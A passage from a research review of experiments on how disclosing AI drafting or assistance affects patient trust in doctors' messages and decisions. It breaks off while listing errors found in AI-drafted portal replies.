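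Another method is to let readers guess the source. In *LLM or Human?*, 69 people with a background in machine learning rated research summaries. Some knew who had written each summary, and the others had to guess. Those who guessed could not reliably identify the AI's work, but their ratings still differed according to their guesses. This is weaker evidence about cause than randomly assigning the notice would give, because a reader who dislikes a summary may guess "AI" for that reason.

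### The Duke experiment on patient messages

The most informative label experiment on messages from doctors took place at Duke University Health System in North Carolina in late 2023. It is the study of patient satisfaction that Healio reported on. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, invited 2,511 members of Duke's patient advisory committee, and 1,455 responded. Over three weeks each participant received three surveys, which asked them to imagine sending a message and getting a reply from "Dr. T". The messages differed in seriousness:

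- The pharmacy never received a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug.
- A new antibiotic is causing nausea.
- A lung scan has found a mass, probably a type of growth that is usually benign.

Three physicians wrote the human replies as they normally would. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote the AI replies, and study physicians checked these for accuracy and made minimal changes. Three topics, two types of author (human or AI) and three notice conditions gave 18 combinations.

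Cavalier and colleagues told participants in the human condition that the message was "created entirely by Dr. T without the use of text generation software". In the AI condition, they said that text generation software had helped to create the message and that Dr T had checked it for accuracy before sending it. The third group saw no notice. The AI notice therefore disclosed both AI use and a human check, although the paper's summary describes it simply as disclosing an AI author. A notice that said only "Written by AI" might have had a larger negative effect. The experiment can't show whether mentioning Dr T's check helped, because no group saw the AI notice without it.

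On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how much they agreed that they were satisfied, that the information was useful and that they felt cared for. The table gives the average differences in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Satisfied | Useful | Cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text over human text | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.37) | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.34) | 0.43 (0.37 to 0.50) |
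| Human notice over AI notice | 0.13 (0.05 to 0.22) | 0.14 (0.07 to 0.21) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| No notice over AI notice | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.17) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) |
| Human notice over no notice | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.12) | 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.13) | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.12) |

A difference of 0.13 points is equivalent to 13 in every 100 people giving a rating one step lower. Most people were satisfied with or without a notice: 82% with the human notice, 81% with none and 78% with the AI notice. The reply itself mattered more than the notice, with 85% satisfied with the AI's replies and 76% with the physicians'. The effect of the notice didn't differ significantly between more serious topics, such as a lung mass, and less serious ones, such as a refill.

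### Whether a disclosed AI draft still comes out ahead

Satisfaction was 0.30 points higher with AI text than with human text, and 0.13 points lower with an AI notice than with a human notice. If these effects simply add, an AI draft with an honest notice still scores 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points higher than a physician's reply with an honest notice, with a rough 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.28 if the two estimates are independent. Patients are used to a physician's reply with no notice. Compared with no notice, the AI notice lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points, so the AI draft's lead over such a reply would be 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points.

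Adding the effects assumes that the notice lowers ratings of an AI draft as much as it lowers ratings of a human reply. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant interaction between the notice and who wrote the reply, but they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one. A modest interaction wouldn't change the 0.17 much, because both averages already include the two combinations being compared.

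The physicians' reply to the refill request was "Sure, will send it over now." The AI's reply was 72 words long, apologized for the inconvenience and thanked the patient for being diligent. A physician with time to write 72 friendly words might have done just as well, so the result doesn't show that patients prefer AI to doctors. But clinics want the software because physicians lack that time. The AI drafts also needed very little correction, whereas in live pilots of such tools, clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026).

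Higher ratings also do not show that a message is safer. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* (Mishuris, Murray and Pandita, 2026) discusses a review of ten studies in which people rated AI's answers as considerably more empathetic than physicians'. In one of those studies, patients gave high ratings to some AI answers that reviewers flagged as potentially harmful, and could not tell them apart from the others. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that their participants showed no automation bias, because they preferred messages they believed came from a clinician. But physicians had checked every reply in that experiment, so participants had no chance to accept a wrong one.

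The participants were not typical patients. They were unpaid volunteers on a hospital's advisory committee, who probably think well of the hospital, and this may explain why satisfaction was so high throughout. Respondents had a median age of 57, and about four in five of those whose education was known had a college degree. The notice had much the same effect across age, sex, race, education and employment, which is mildly reassuring, but all the participants came from one health system. None of the three questions was about trust. The closest was perhaps the one about feeling cared for, where the notice lowered ratings most.

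### The wording patients preferred

Cavalier and colleagues then asked the participants to rank five notices by how comfortable they felt with Dr T's use of automated tools, and 893 did. The wordings below are shortened.

| Notice | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Dr T with the support of automated tools | 33% | 18% |
| Created with text generation software and checked for accuracy by Dr T | 25% | 27% |
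| Reviewed and edited by Dr T using automated tools, to improve the care experience | 18% | 8% |
| Drafted with automated tools; Dr T has reviewed and edited it | 15% | 12% |
| Reviewed and edited by Dr T using artificial intelligence, to care for the patient more effectively | 9% | 35% |

Duke is adopting the winning notice, which Cavalier and colleagues describe as the shortest. Its average rank among the five notices was 2.69, only slightly better than the 2.73 for "reviewed and edited by Dr T using automated tools", which far fewer people ranked last. The least popular notice was the only one to contain the words "artificial intelligence". It closely resembles the third-place notice, which suggests that many people disliked the term itself.

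The preferred notice is also the only one that calls Dr T the writer, which is hard to defend as true if the software wrote the message and Dr T changed nothing. The researchers asked which notice made people comfortable, not which one told them the most about who had done what. A vague notice may be comfortable because it leaves out the part that worries people. The second notice describes the work more accurately, but it divided participants. About a quarter ranked it first, and slightly more ranked it last.

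### Advertisements for doctors who use AI

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) tested the mention of AI alone, without a message from the doctor that readers could also judge. In January 2025, they showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors, like those on billboards or social media. One group's advertisements didn't mention AI. For the other three groups, the advertisement added that the doctor used AI for administration, for diagnosis or for treatment. Everyone rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

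| Average rating | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating by a statistically significant amount. Trustworthiness fell by 0.22 to 0.27 points, and willingness to make an appointment fell by 0.29 to 0.46. Reis and colleagues call these effects relatively small. The 95% intervals extend about 0.1 points either side of each average rating, and slightly more for appointments.

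The three uses of AI did not differ significantly on any rating. Doctors who used AI for paperwork still seemed less empathetic, which is surprising because less paperwork should leave more time for patients. Perhaps people who read "AI" in an advertisement assumed that the doctor also used it for other things. Administrative use scored slightly higher on appointments than the other two uses, by 0.16 or 0.17 points, and a larger study might find that this difference is real.

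The results probably overstate how much trust a clinic would lose by adding a notice to its messages. Someone reading an advertisement knows nothing else about the doctor and can easily choose another, but the patient who gets the potassium message already has a doctor and has an answer to judge. An advertiser who mentions AI also seems proud of it, whereas a notice under a blood-test result only discloses it.

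### When AI advises the doctor

An earlier Dutch experiment on clinical decision support found a smaller effect. *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) reports data collected in April 2019, before most people had heard of generative AI. The 398 participants, from the patient panel of a hospital in Utrecht, each read one of two stories in which a doctor recommended a treatment with or without help from AI. In the high-risk story they were the parents of a premature baby who might have sepsis, and in the low-risk one they had rheumatoid arthritis. They then rated the doctor's competence, integrity and benevolence from 1 to 7.

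Trust was high, and AI made no statistically significant difference overall in either story. In the high-risk story, the median competence rating was 5.8 without AI and 5.6 with it, and the median integrity rating was 6.3 and 6.0. Among women, the differences were larger and significant. They rated competence 6.0 without AI and 5.4 with it, and integrity 6.5 and 5.8. Zondag and colleagues conclude that AI may harm the patient-physician relationship, especially for women and in high-risk situations.

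The researchers had too little evidence for that conclusion. Only 40 women read the high-risk story that included AI. The researchers also looked for differences by sex, age, education, trust in health care and trust in technology, on three ratings in two stories. That is as many as 30 tests, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

Newer experiments suggest that patients' reactions depend on what the AI does. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked 489 people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. The doctor used no AI, AI that only highlighted features in the images, or AI that also suggested a diagnosis, and always made the final decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the decision was 5.28 without AI and 5.00 when the AI suggested a diagnosis. Highlighting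 alone did not measurably lower trust, which averaged 5.37.

In a second experiment, with 570 people, the suggested diagnosis scored 0.64 points lower than highlighting when the doctor looked at the AI's output and the images together. When the doctor formed an independent view first, the difference shrank to about 0.18 and was no longer significant. Participants in the first experiment had asked for this order in their comments because they feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor.

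These results seem to conflict with the advertisement study, in which even mentioning administrative AI reduced trust. The most likely explanation is that the German participants could read what the doctor did with the software, while the Americans saw only a line in an advertisement and had to imagine the rest. But the samples also differed. The Germans were about 25 on average and mostly students or people studying alongside a job, while the Americans averaged 46 and roughly matched the national population.

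People who say they trust a doctor less may still follow the doctor's advice. In the first German experiment, willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three groups, though in the second it fell with a suggested diagnosis. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,185 US adults about six decisions, such as whether to have a biopsy. The odds that people would trust rather than distrust the doctor were 41% lower when the doctor used AI than when the doctor used a simple risk calculator, but the odds that they would take the recommended step were only 16% lower. Part of the gap may have arisen because the researchers told participants that calculators can easily explain their predictions and that AI can't always do so.

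### Legitimacy and getting caught

The loss of trust also occurs outside medicine. Schilke and Reimann, whose work is also relevant to lawyers, found it in many kinds of working relationships across 13 experiments. The University of Arizona reports drops of 16% to 20%. Trust still fell when the researchers used gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed its output.

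Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 paper, develop their explanation that AI-assisted work seems less legitimate. They divide legitimacy into three perceptions and test them in sequence:

1. Typicality: whether this is how such work normally gets done.
2. Commitment: whether the person is putting in effort and taking responsibility.
3. Authenticity: whether the result reflects the person's own judgment.

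In their experiment, disclosure lowered the first, which in turn lowered the second, then the third, and finally trust. In the case of the potassium message, a patient who learns about the drafting tool would first think that doctors don't usually answer this way, then that Dr T couldn't be bothered, and finally that the advice isn't really Dr T's.

If this account is right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes normal in medicine, because the sequence starts with a departure from the norm. Schilke and Reimann would still expect doubts about effort and judgment to matter, and a patient could have those doubts even about an ordinary tool. In their essay on the 13 experiments, published by the University of Arizona, they say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade. Participants in the Duke experiment saw its notices in 2023, so repeating it with the same notices would be a fairly cheap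 way to find out.

Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with an AI detector, and less when people disclosed it themselves. A clinic that keeps quiet therefore risks losing more trust than it would by disclosing. If, to take an invented figure, exposure reduced trust three times as much as a notice, keeping quiet would preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below one in three. A clinic would struggle to estimate either the real multiple or the chance of exposure. But patients can learn about a drafting tool from a news report, a receptionist or a lawsuit, and a single report could expose years of messages at once.

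The calculation also leaves out whether patients are owed the information. Cavalier and colleagues conclude that health systems should disclose AI despite the small loss of satisfaction, because patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from. The small loss makes that position easier to hold, but a larger one would not have refuted it.

### Behavior, real care and long relationships

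Almost all of these experiments measured only questionnaire answers. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026), a journalism study, also measured behavior. It gave 40 people news stories with no AI notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered their stated trust and their rate of subscribing, but both notices made readers more likely to check the sources. With 40 participants, this is weak evidence. Still, a clinic should want roughly this from a short notice: it prompts checking without much loss of trust. If the patient on lisinopril reads such a notice and writes back to ask whether the drug matters, the notice has worked, even if a survey would record slightly lower trust.

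No published field trial from 2026 or earlier appears to have randomly added an AI notice to real messages from doctors and measured what patients did next. The largest recent study of real messages, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), covers 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, but it evaluates the quality of AI drafts. Most studies of drafted replies use simulated messages or old, de-identified ones, and the live pilots mainly track how often clinicians use the drafts and how much they edit them. Mishuris and colleagues, who call for randomized trials, suggest measuring how often patients ask follow-up questions, seek confirmation elsewhere and follow the plan.

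A California clinic could run such a trial lawfully, because AB 3030 exempts reviewed messages. Dr T would review every draft as usual, and the software would add a notice to a random half of them. The clinic could then compare how many patients in each half replied with a question and how many had the repeat blood test on time. UC San Diego Health already puts a notice on its messages, so it would have to remove the notice from some of them, which patients might reasonably resent.

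Such a trial would need to run for a long time to capture the effect on an established relationship. Schaffernak and colleagues set their stories in unfamiliar clinics so that participants would not think of their own doctors. Real patients often know the doctor, which may make the notice less damaging to trust. In interviews and focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), some patients felt little need to hear about AI because they trusted their physician, and one compared the physician to a plumber, whose tools don't concern anyone else. Others wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. A patient who has seen Dr T for ten years may not mind the first notice, or may start to wonder, around the twentieth, how much of the advice has been Dr T's.

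## Whether naming a human reviewer restores trust

Experiments so far give little support to the idea that a clinic can regain any trust it loses by mentioning AI if it also names a doctor who checked the message. People do seem to care what the doctor did, though.

To test whether naming a human reviewer restores trust, researchers need at least three groups who read the same advice under different labels: AI alone, AI with a doctor, and a doctor alone. Comparing the first two groups shows how much trust the doctor's involvement adds, and comparing the last two shows how much less readers still trust the advice when AI is involved. The Duke experiment allowed only the second comparison, because its only AI notice also mentioned Dr T's check.

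### Identical advice from a doctor, a chatbot or both

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) made both comparisons in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, a year before their advertisement study. In two experiments, a total of 2,280 people read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT 3.5 drafted the answers, and a physician edited them, added information and checked their accuracy. A third of the participants read that the answers came from a human physician, a third that they came from AI, and a third that they came from both.

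The paper shortens the third label to "human + AI", but the fuller wording matters. In the second experiment, after giving their ratings, participants in this group read that all responses on the platform "are reviewed by a licensed medical doctor". At the end, all participants had to pick the source they had seen, and the right answer for this group was "an AI-supported chatbot, revised and supplemented by a licensed medical doctor". The researchers excluded the 137 people who picked wrongly, so everyone left in the group knew about the doctor by then. A poster of the same title by Reis (2024) calls the condition "Human utilizing AI", which makes the doctor sound more like the author than the checker.

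The table gives the results of the first experiment, which had 350 people in each group. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Rating | Doctor over AI | Doctor over doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.28 (0.13 to 0.43) | 0.29 (0.15 to 0.44) |
| Empathy | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.26 (0.11 to 0.41) |
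| Comprehensibility | No significant difference | No significant difference |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.28, a random person from the "doctor" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

The two columns are almost the same, so the doctor's involvement did not measurably reduce the penalty. But an experiment of this size could easily miss a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations, so the doctor's involvement may still have reduced the penalty by up to about half.

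The second experiment showed the same pattern in a sample of 1,230 people that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants were also less willing to follow the advice under either AI label, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when offered a link to the platform, 19.3% of the "doctor" group saved it, as did 18.5% of the "AI" group and 22.9% of the group told about both. Neither AI group differed significantly from the "doctor" group. Saving a link requires no commitment and may only show curiosity, so this is weak evidence that the lower ratings would not affect behavior.

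Only the third label was true, because a physician had revised a chatbot's drafts. Readers penalized it as much as the false claim that AI had done the work alone.

*Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (Guo and Chen, 2025) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment with 249 people, who trusted a human physician's diagnosis more than one from AI or from "human-involved AI".

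### "Doctor assisted by AI"

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) varied the quality of the advice as well as the label. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI's answers, 56% of which counted as highly accurate. The experiments used 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers.

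In their third experiment, 100 people each rated ten answers and were told that all of them came from a "Doctor", from "AI" or from a "Doctor assisted by AI". The label made little difference to most ratings, including whether people would follow the advice. But people found the accurate AI answers more trustworthy under the "Doctor" label than under either of the others. As in the studies by Reis and colleagues, adding a doctor to the AI label did not raise the rating to the level of the doctor alone. For the inaccurate AI answers, the label had no significant effect on trustworthiness.

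Shekar and colleagues think that a good source and a good answer reinforce each other, so a doctor's name helps only if the answer is good, but their experiment was too small to establish this. Only about 33 people saw each label, and each of them read three or four inaccurate answers. An effect that is significant for one kind of answer and not for another may still be the same size for both. The researchers also tested several ratings on three kinds of answer, which makes a chance result more likely. The label effects may be small because people who can read a whole answer judge it by its content rather than its label.

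Both papers are from 2024 and used models that are now very old. People have since had much more practice with AI, and newer studies have examined more precisely what the human does.

### Clinician presence against AI performance

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 US adults in December 2024 using a conjoint design, a method that estimates how much each feature of an option influences people's choices. Participants imagined visiting a clinic where AI would diagnose their rash from a photograph. They compared two versions of the visit, chose one, and rated their trust in each diagnosis. Each person did this six times, for a total of 36,000 rated visits.

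The visits differed in six features, which the survey set at random: how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data had trained the AI, and whether the Food and Drug Administration, the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved it. Because of the random assignment, visits with a clinician were on average no different in other ways from visits without one. The effect of a clinician is therefore a simple subtraction:

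> effect = share of visits with a clinician that people chose − share of visits without a clinician that people chose

The result was 0.184. People had to choose one visit from each pair, so they chose half of all visits, which means they must have chosen about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. If the survey drew the two visits in a pair independently, people chose the visit with a clinician about 68% of the time when only one of the two had one.

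| Feature | Compared with | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 points |
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 points |
| Training data representative of the US | No information about the data | 11.9 points |
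| FDA approval | No FDA approval | 11.1 points |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No such certification | 11.1 points |
| Local hospital certification | No such certification | 7.8 points |

Trust followed much the same pattern. Wighton (2026) reported in *Medical AI* that AI outperforming specialists raised trust by 0.68 points on a five-point scale.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that AI performance matters most to patients, ahead of a clinician's presence. That holds over the full range they tested, but the range includes AI that is worse than a general practitioner, which a clinic should not use. If the AI is already as good as a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, while having a clinician present adds 18.4. On those figures, a clinic with AI that good would win over more patients by adding a clinician than by buying much better software.

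The benefit of a clinician in the conjoint survey seems to contradict the experiments by Reis and colleagues, in which a doctor's involvement added nothing. One likely reason for the difference is that people in the survey compared two visits side by side, so the clinician stood out, whereas each of Reis and colleagues' participants saw only one label. Another is that a clinician in the room can look at the rash and answer questions. The survey told people only that a clinician was "present during the visit", not that the clinician had checked the AI's diagnosis. Bracic and colleagues treat presence as a proxy for oversight, but patients may value a clinician's presence even without oversight.

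The published effects are also averages over all the other features, so they don't show whether people still want a clinician as much when the AI outperforms specialists. A clinic would need to know this for software like IDx-DR, which screens eyes without a clinician.

### Letting the doctor judge first

The German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues provide the best evidence that a human's role can remove the penalty. The full results of the second one, on scales from 1 to 7, show how each way of working compares with a doctor who used no AI:

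| How the doctor worked | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Own assessment first, then AI highlighting | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Own assessment first, then AI diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the doctor judged first, an AI diagnosis did not lower trust compared with using no AI. When the doctor saw everything at once, trust was 0.30 points lower than without AI. Doctors who used AI only for highlighting were trusted more than doctors without AI, though not in the first experiment.

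The doctor made the final decision in every version, so telling patients that a doctor decided would have been true even where trust fell. Participants seem to have wanted evidence that the doctor had thought independently. One wrote that the AI was not unsettling, "but only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand".

Readers can easily miss whether the doctor gave an assessment first. Of 850 participants, the researchers excluded 81 who could not recall what the AI had done and 108 who could not recall whether the doctor had gone first, though including them left the pattern of results unchanged. These people had just read four detailed stories, so a patient skimming one line under a blood-test result might well overlook the order of events too.

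Judging first also takes longer, because Dr T would have to look at the potassium result and the medication list, and decide when to repeat the test, before opening the AI's draft. The software would save the clinic less time, though it could still do the writing. But the clinic could truthfully tell the patient that "Dr T decided when to repeat your test before seeing the AI's suggestion", which is a much stronger statement of human authority than "reviewed by Dr T".

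Reading a scan before using AI might also protect the doctor. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a mock malpractice study about a physician who had rejected correct AI advice. Laypeople judged the physician less harshly if the physician had first read the scan without AI.

### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A notice about review rarely includes the AI's original recommendation. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) tested what happens when patients can see it. They asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a scan for lung cancer. Some read only a radiologist's report, which described a 7-millimeter nodule with a low risk of cancer and advised another scan in six months. The rest also saw a reading by "LungDetect AI", which either agreed or disagreed with the radiologist's.

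When the AI and the radiologist agreed, participants supported the radiologist's advice about as strongly (4.55 on a scale from 1 to 6) as when there was no AI (4.57). Mentioning an AI that agreed therefore neither raised nor lowered support for the advice, which also doesn't fit the idea of a fixed penalty for AI.

Support dropped to 4.01 when the AI measured the nodule at 9 millimeters and recommended immediate further imaging, while the radiologist still advised waiting. In that group, 47.9% chose the radiologist's plan, compared with 63.0% of those who had heard from the radiologist alone. When the radiologist was the one who wanted more testing, the disagreement did not reduce support, and 64.5% followed the radiologist's recommendation.

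Participants could not tell which reading was right, so they were not rewarding accuracy. Many apparently preferred whoever took the possible cancer more seriously. Madanay and colleagues measured this preference separately and found that the 40% who generally favor doing everything possible were especially unhappy with a radiologist who recommended less than the AI. People who prefer to avoid treatment disliked a radiologist who recommended more than the AI, but were no happier than others with one who recommended less.

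This creates a difficult incentive for clinics. When a doctor overrules the AI, that is some of the best evidence that the review was real, but a patient who learns about it may trust the doctor less. If the tool suggested repeating the potassium test in two days and Dr T had a good reason to wait two weeks, telling the patient all of this could make them less willing to wait. Madanay and colleagues worry that doctors will respond by agreeing with the AI or ordering more tests than patients need.

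People may be more likely to side with a doctor over AI if they can talk to the doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) found that disagreements between AI and physicians were uncommon and rarely led people to side with the AI. Most asked for clarification, reconsidered the AI's answer after hearing the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor. Participants in the scan experiment had none of these options.

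### "Assisted by", "reviewed by" and "decided by"

These studies are often grouped together as evidence about AI with a human in charge, but they tested different claims.

| Claim | What the doctor did | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted by AI | Gave the answer, with some help | Shekar and colleagues | Less trust in accurate AI answers than under "Doctor" |
| Reviewed by a doctor | Checked what AI had written | Reis and colleagues, second experiment | No measurable gain over AI alone |
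| Decided by a doctor | Chose the diagnosis or treatment | Schaffernak and colleagues | No loss of trust if the doctor judged first |

"Reviewed by a doctor" implies that the AI did the original thinking, while "decided by a doctor" attributes the decision to the doctor. People seem to care most about who makes the decision, though the AI may still have influenced it.

Few studies test the second claim, although it is the one clinics with drafting tools are most likely to need. Even the second experiment by Reis and colleagues used the label "revised and supplemented", which describes more than a review, because a reviewer might change nothing. Mentioning a human check did not prevent the small loss of satisfaction that Cavalier and colleagues found at Duke, or the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments outside medicine.

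A 2026 survey of 524 US adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, suggests why physician review of AI output is so unpopular. Asked which approach to a complex diagnosis they trusted most, 62.8% chose a physician working alone, 26.7% chose a physician who made a diagnosis and then consulted AI, and only 7.8% chose AI making the diagnosis with a physician checking it. Respondents could still trust the last approach fairly well without ranking it first. But the order matches the German results, and 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future physicians might rely too heavily on AI.

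An explicit promise that a human still makes the decision may help. Reis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after such a promise. More detail about oversight may not help, though. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on social media labels, describes a news study in which detailed notices about AI use, human oversight and accountability lowered readers' trust. Because the notices combined these topics, the information about oversight may not have caused the drop.

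None of these experiments named a reviewer whom the participant already knew. "A licensed medical doctor" is anonymous, and "Dr. T" at Duke was imaginary. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of a university course that used AI study materials checked by an expert, suggests that familiarity could matter. Students placed their trust in the checker, whom they knew from tutorials, rather than in the AI model. An unknown or anonymous checker may have less effect on trust, according to the study. If patients behave like those students, a notice naming their own doctor could work better than any label tested so far.

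### Trust and warranted trust

If naming Dr T restored trust, the clinic would benefit, but the patient would benefit only if that trust matched how reliable the advice was.

If 10 of every 100 AI drafts contain a serious mistake and Dr T catches half of them, 95 of the 100 messages sent are right instead of 90. A patient who knew these figures would be justified in having 95% confidence in a reviewed message, up from 90%. If "reviewed by Dr T" raised the patient's confidence to 99%, the last four points would be unwarranted. If the review was nominal and Dr T caught nothing, the whole increase would be unwarranted.

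An accurate average doesn't help patients tell which messages are wrong, because the same notice appears on the 95 good messages and the five bad ones. The patient on lisinopril needs to doubt one particular message, and Dr T's name may discourage that doubt. Review can therefore make messages safer overall while making patients less likely to question the mistakes that remain.

People are not good at spotting such mistakes without help. In an experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people who saw answers without labels rated their tendency to follow the advice at 4.00 out of 5 for accurate AI answers and 3.85 for inaccurate ones, a difference that was not significant. The doctors' answers scored 3.68. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), gave 1,502 US adults advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the nurse the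 most credible source, but they also found advice that matched common expectations more credible than accurate advice that did not, and this affected credibility about as much as the source did.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by professionals or by AI, with some of each labeled correctly and some incorrectly. People trusted the AI's text more, but they also trusted text labeled as human more than text labeled as AI, whoever had written it. A false claim of human authorship would apparently raise trust as much as a true one. The same may hold for a false claim of human review, but the study didn't test that.

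A notice can also become less trustworthy over time. *Verified, not generated* warns that a label may keep reassuring people after the checking has become cursory, for example because the amount of AI material has grown faster than the time available to check it. Students who had learned to rely on the label would then be worse off than if they had never seen it. As a remedy, the study proposes a record of what was checked, by whom and when, which is close to what a clinic's own logs could provide.

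Clinics should not try to keep trust low, because patients who distrust good advice may skip a test they need. A clinic that reviews its messages properly has good reason to tell patients so. A notice should raise trust by about as much as the review improves the advice, and prompt patients to ask about anything the review did not cover.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of the experiments above can show whether "reviewed by Dr T" helps patients trust the right messages. Shekar and colleagues came closest by varying accuracy, but they tested the notice "assisted by AI", and their sample was small. A better experiment would vary both the notice and the accuracy of the advice.

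For the potassium message, researchers could write two versions. One would mention that lisinopril can raise potassium and bring the repeat test forward. The other would wrongly state that none of the patient's medicines affects potassium. Participants would know that they were taking lisinopril and have the drug's leaflet, so they would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Each version would appear under one of five notices:

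- no notice;
- "Written by AI";
- "Written by AI and reviewed by Dr T";
- "Dr T decided on this advice before seeing the AI's suggestion";
- "Written by Dr T".

Both parts of this design have precedents. Sun and colleagues separated the label from the real author. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, a 2026 experiment on hospital discharge instructions, altered critical medical details in three places in some of the AI's summaries. It showed participants the original instructions alongside the summaries. Real patients would seldom have the originals, so the new experiment should not give participants any such text to check against.

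The main question would be whether people follow the advice or contact the clinic first. Measuring average trust would not be enough, because quite different outcomes can raise it. The figures below are invented.

| Notice and possible outcome | Follow the right advice | Follow the wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Written by AI" | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| "Reviewed by Dr T", if it helps people judge | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
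| "Reviewed by Dr T", if it raises all trust equally | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| "Reviewed by Dr T", if it hides mistakes | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

In all three outcomes, the notice about review increases the share of people who follow the advice, but only in the first does it help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The number to look for is therefore the change in the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice.

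The experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between two notices. Detecting a change of the same size in the gap would take about 1,400 people in each of four groups, because the gap is itself a difference between two groups. Comparing the gap under just two notices, "Written by AI" and "Written by AI and reviewed by Dr T", would therefore take about 5,600 people, over four times as many as in the larger experiment by Reis and colleagues. Having each person judge several messages would reduce that number.

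A clinic could then test the notices on real patients, but it could not deliberately send them wrong advice. Instead, it could randomly assign notices to messages that Dr T had reviewed, and have independent doctors recheck a sample soon afterwards. The doctors would find some mistakes, which the clinic would correct with the patient at once. Over enough messages, the researchers could see whether patients who had read "reviewed by Dr T" were less likely than others to question a mistake before being told about it.

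## Whether the stated review happens and catches errors

A doctor who catches half the mistakes in AI drafts is a useful reviewer, but physicians in the best-known experiment caught only about a third. Studies of real clinics are more encouraging in some ways, but they also show why a patient can't know from "reviewed by Dr T" how much safer the review has made the message.

### Four bad drafts among eighteen

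Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it to an imaginary patient. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

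- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply about stomach viruses for a child who showed signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

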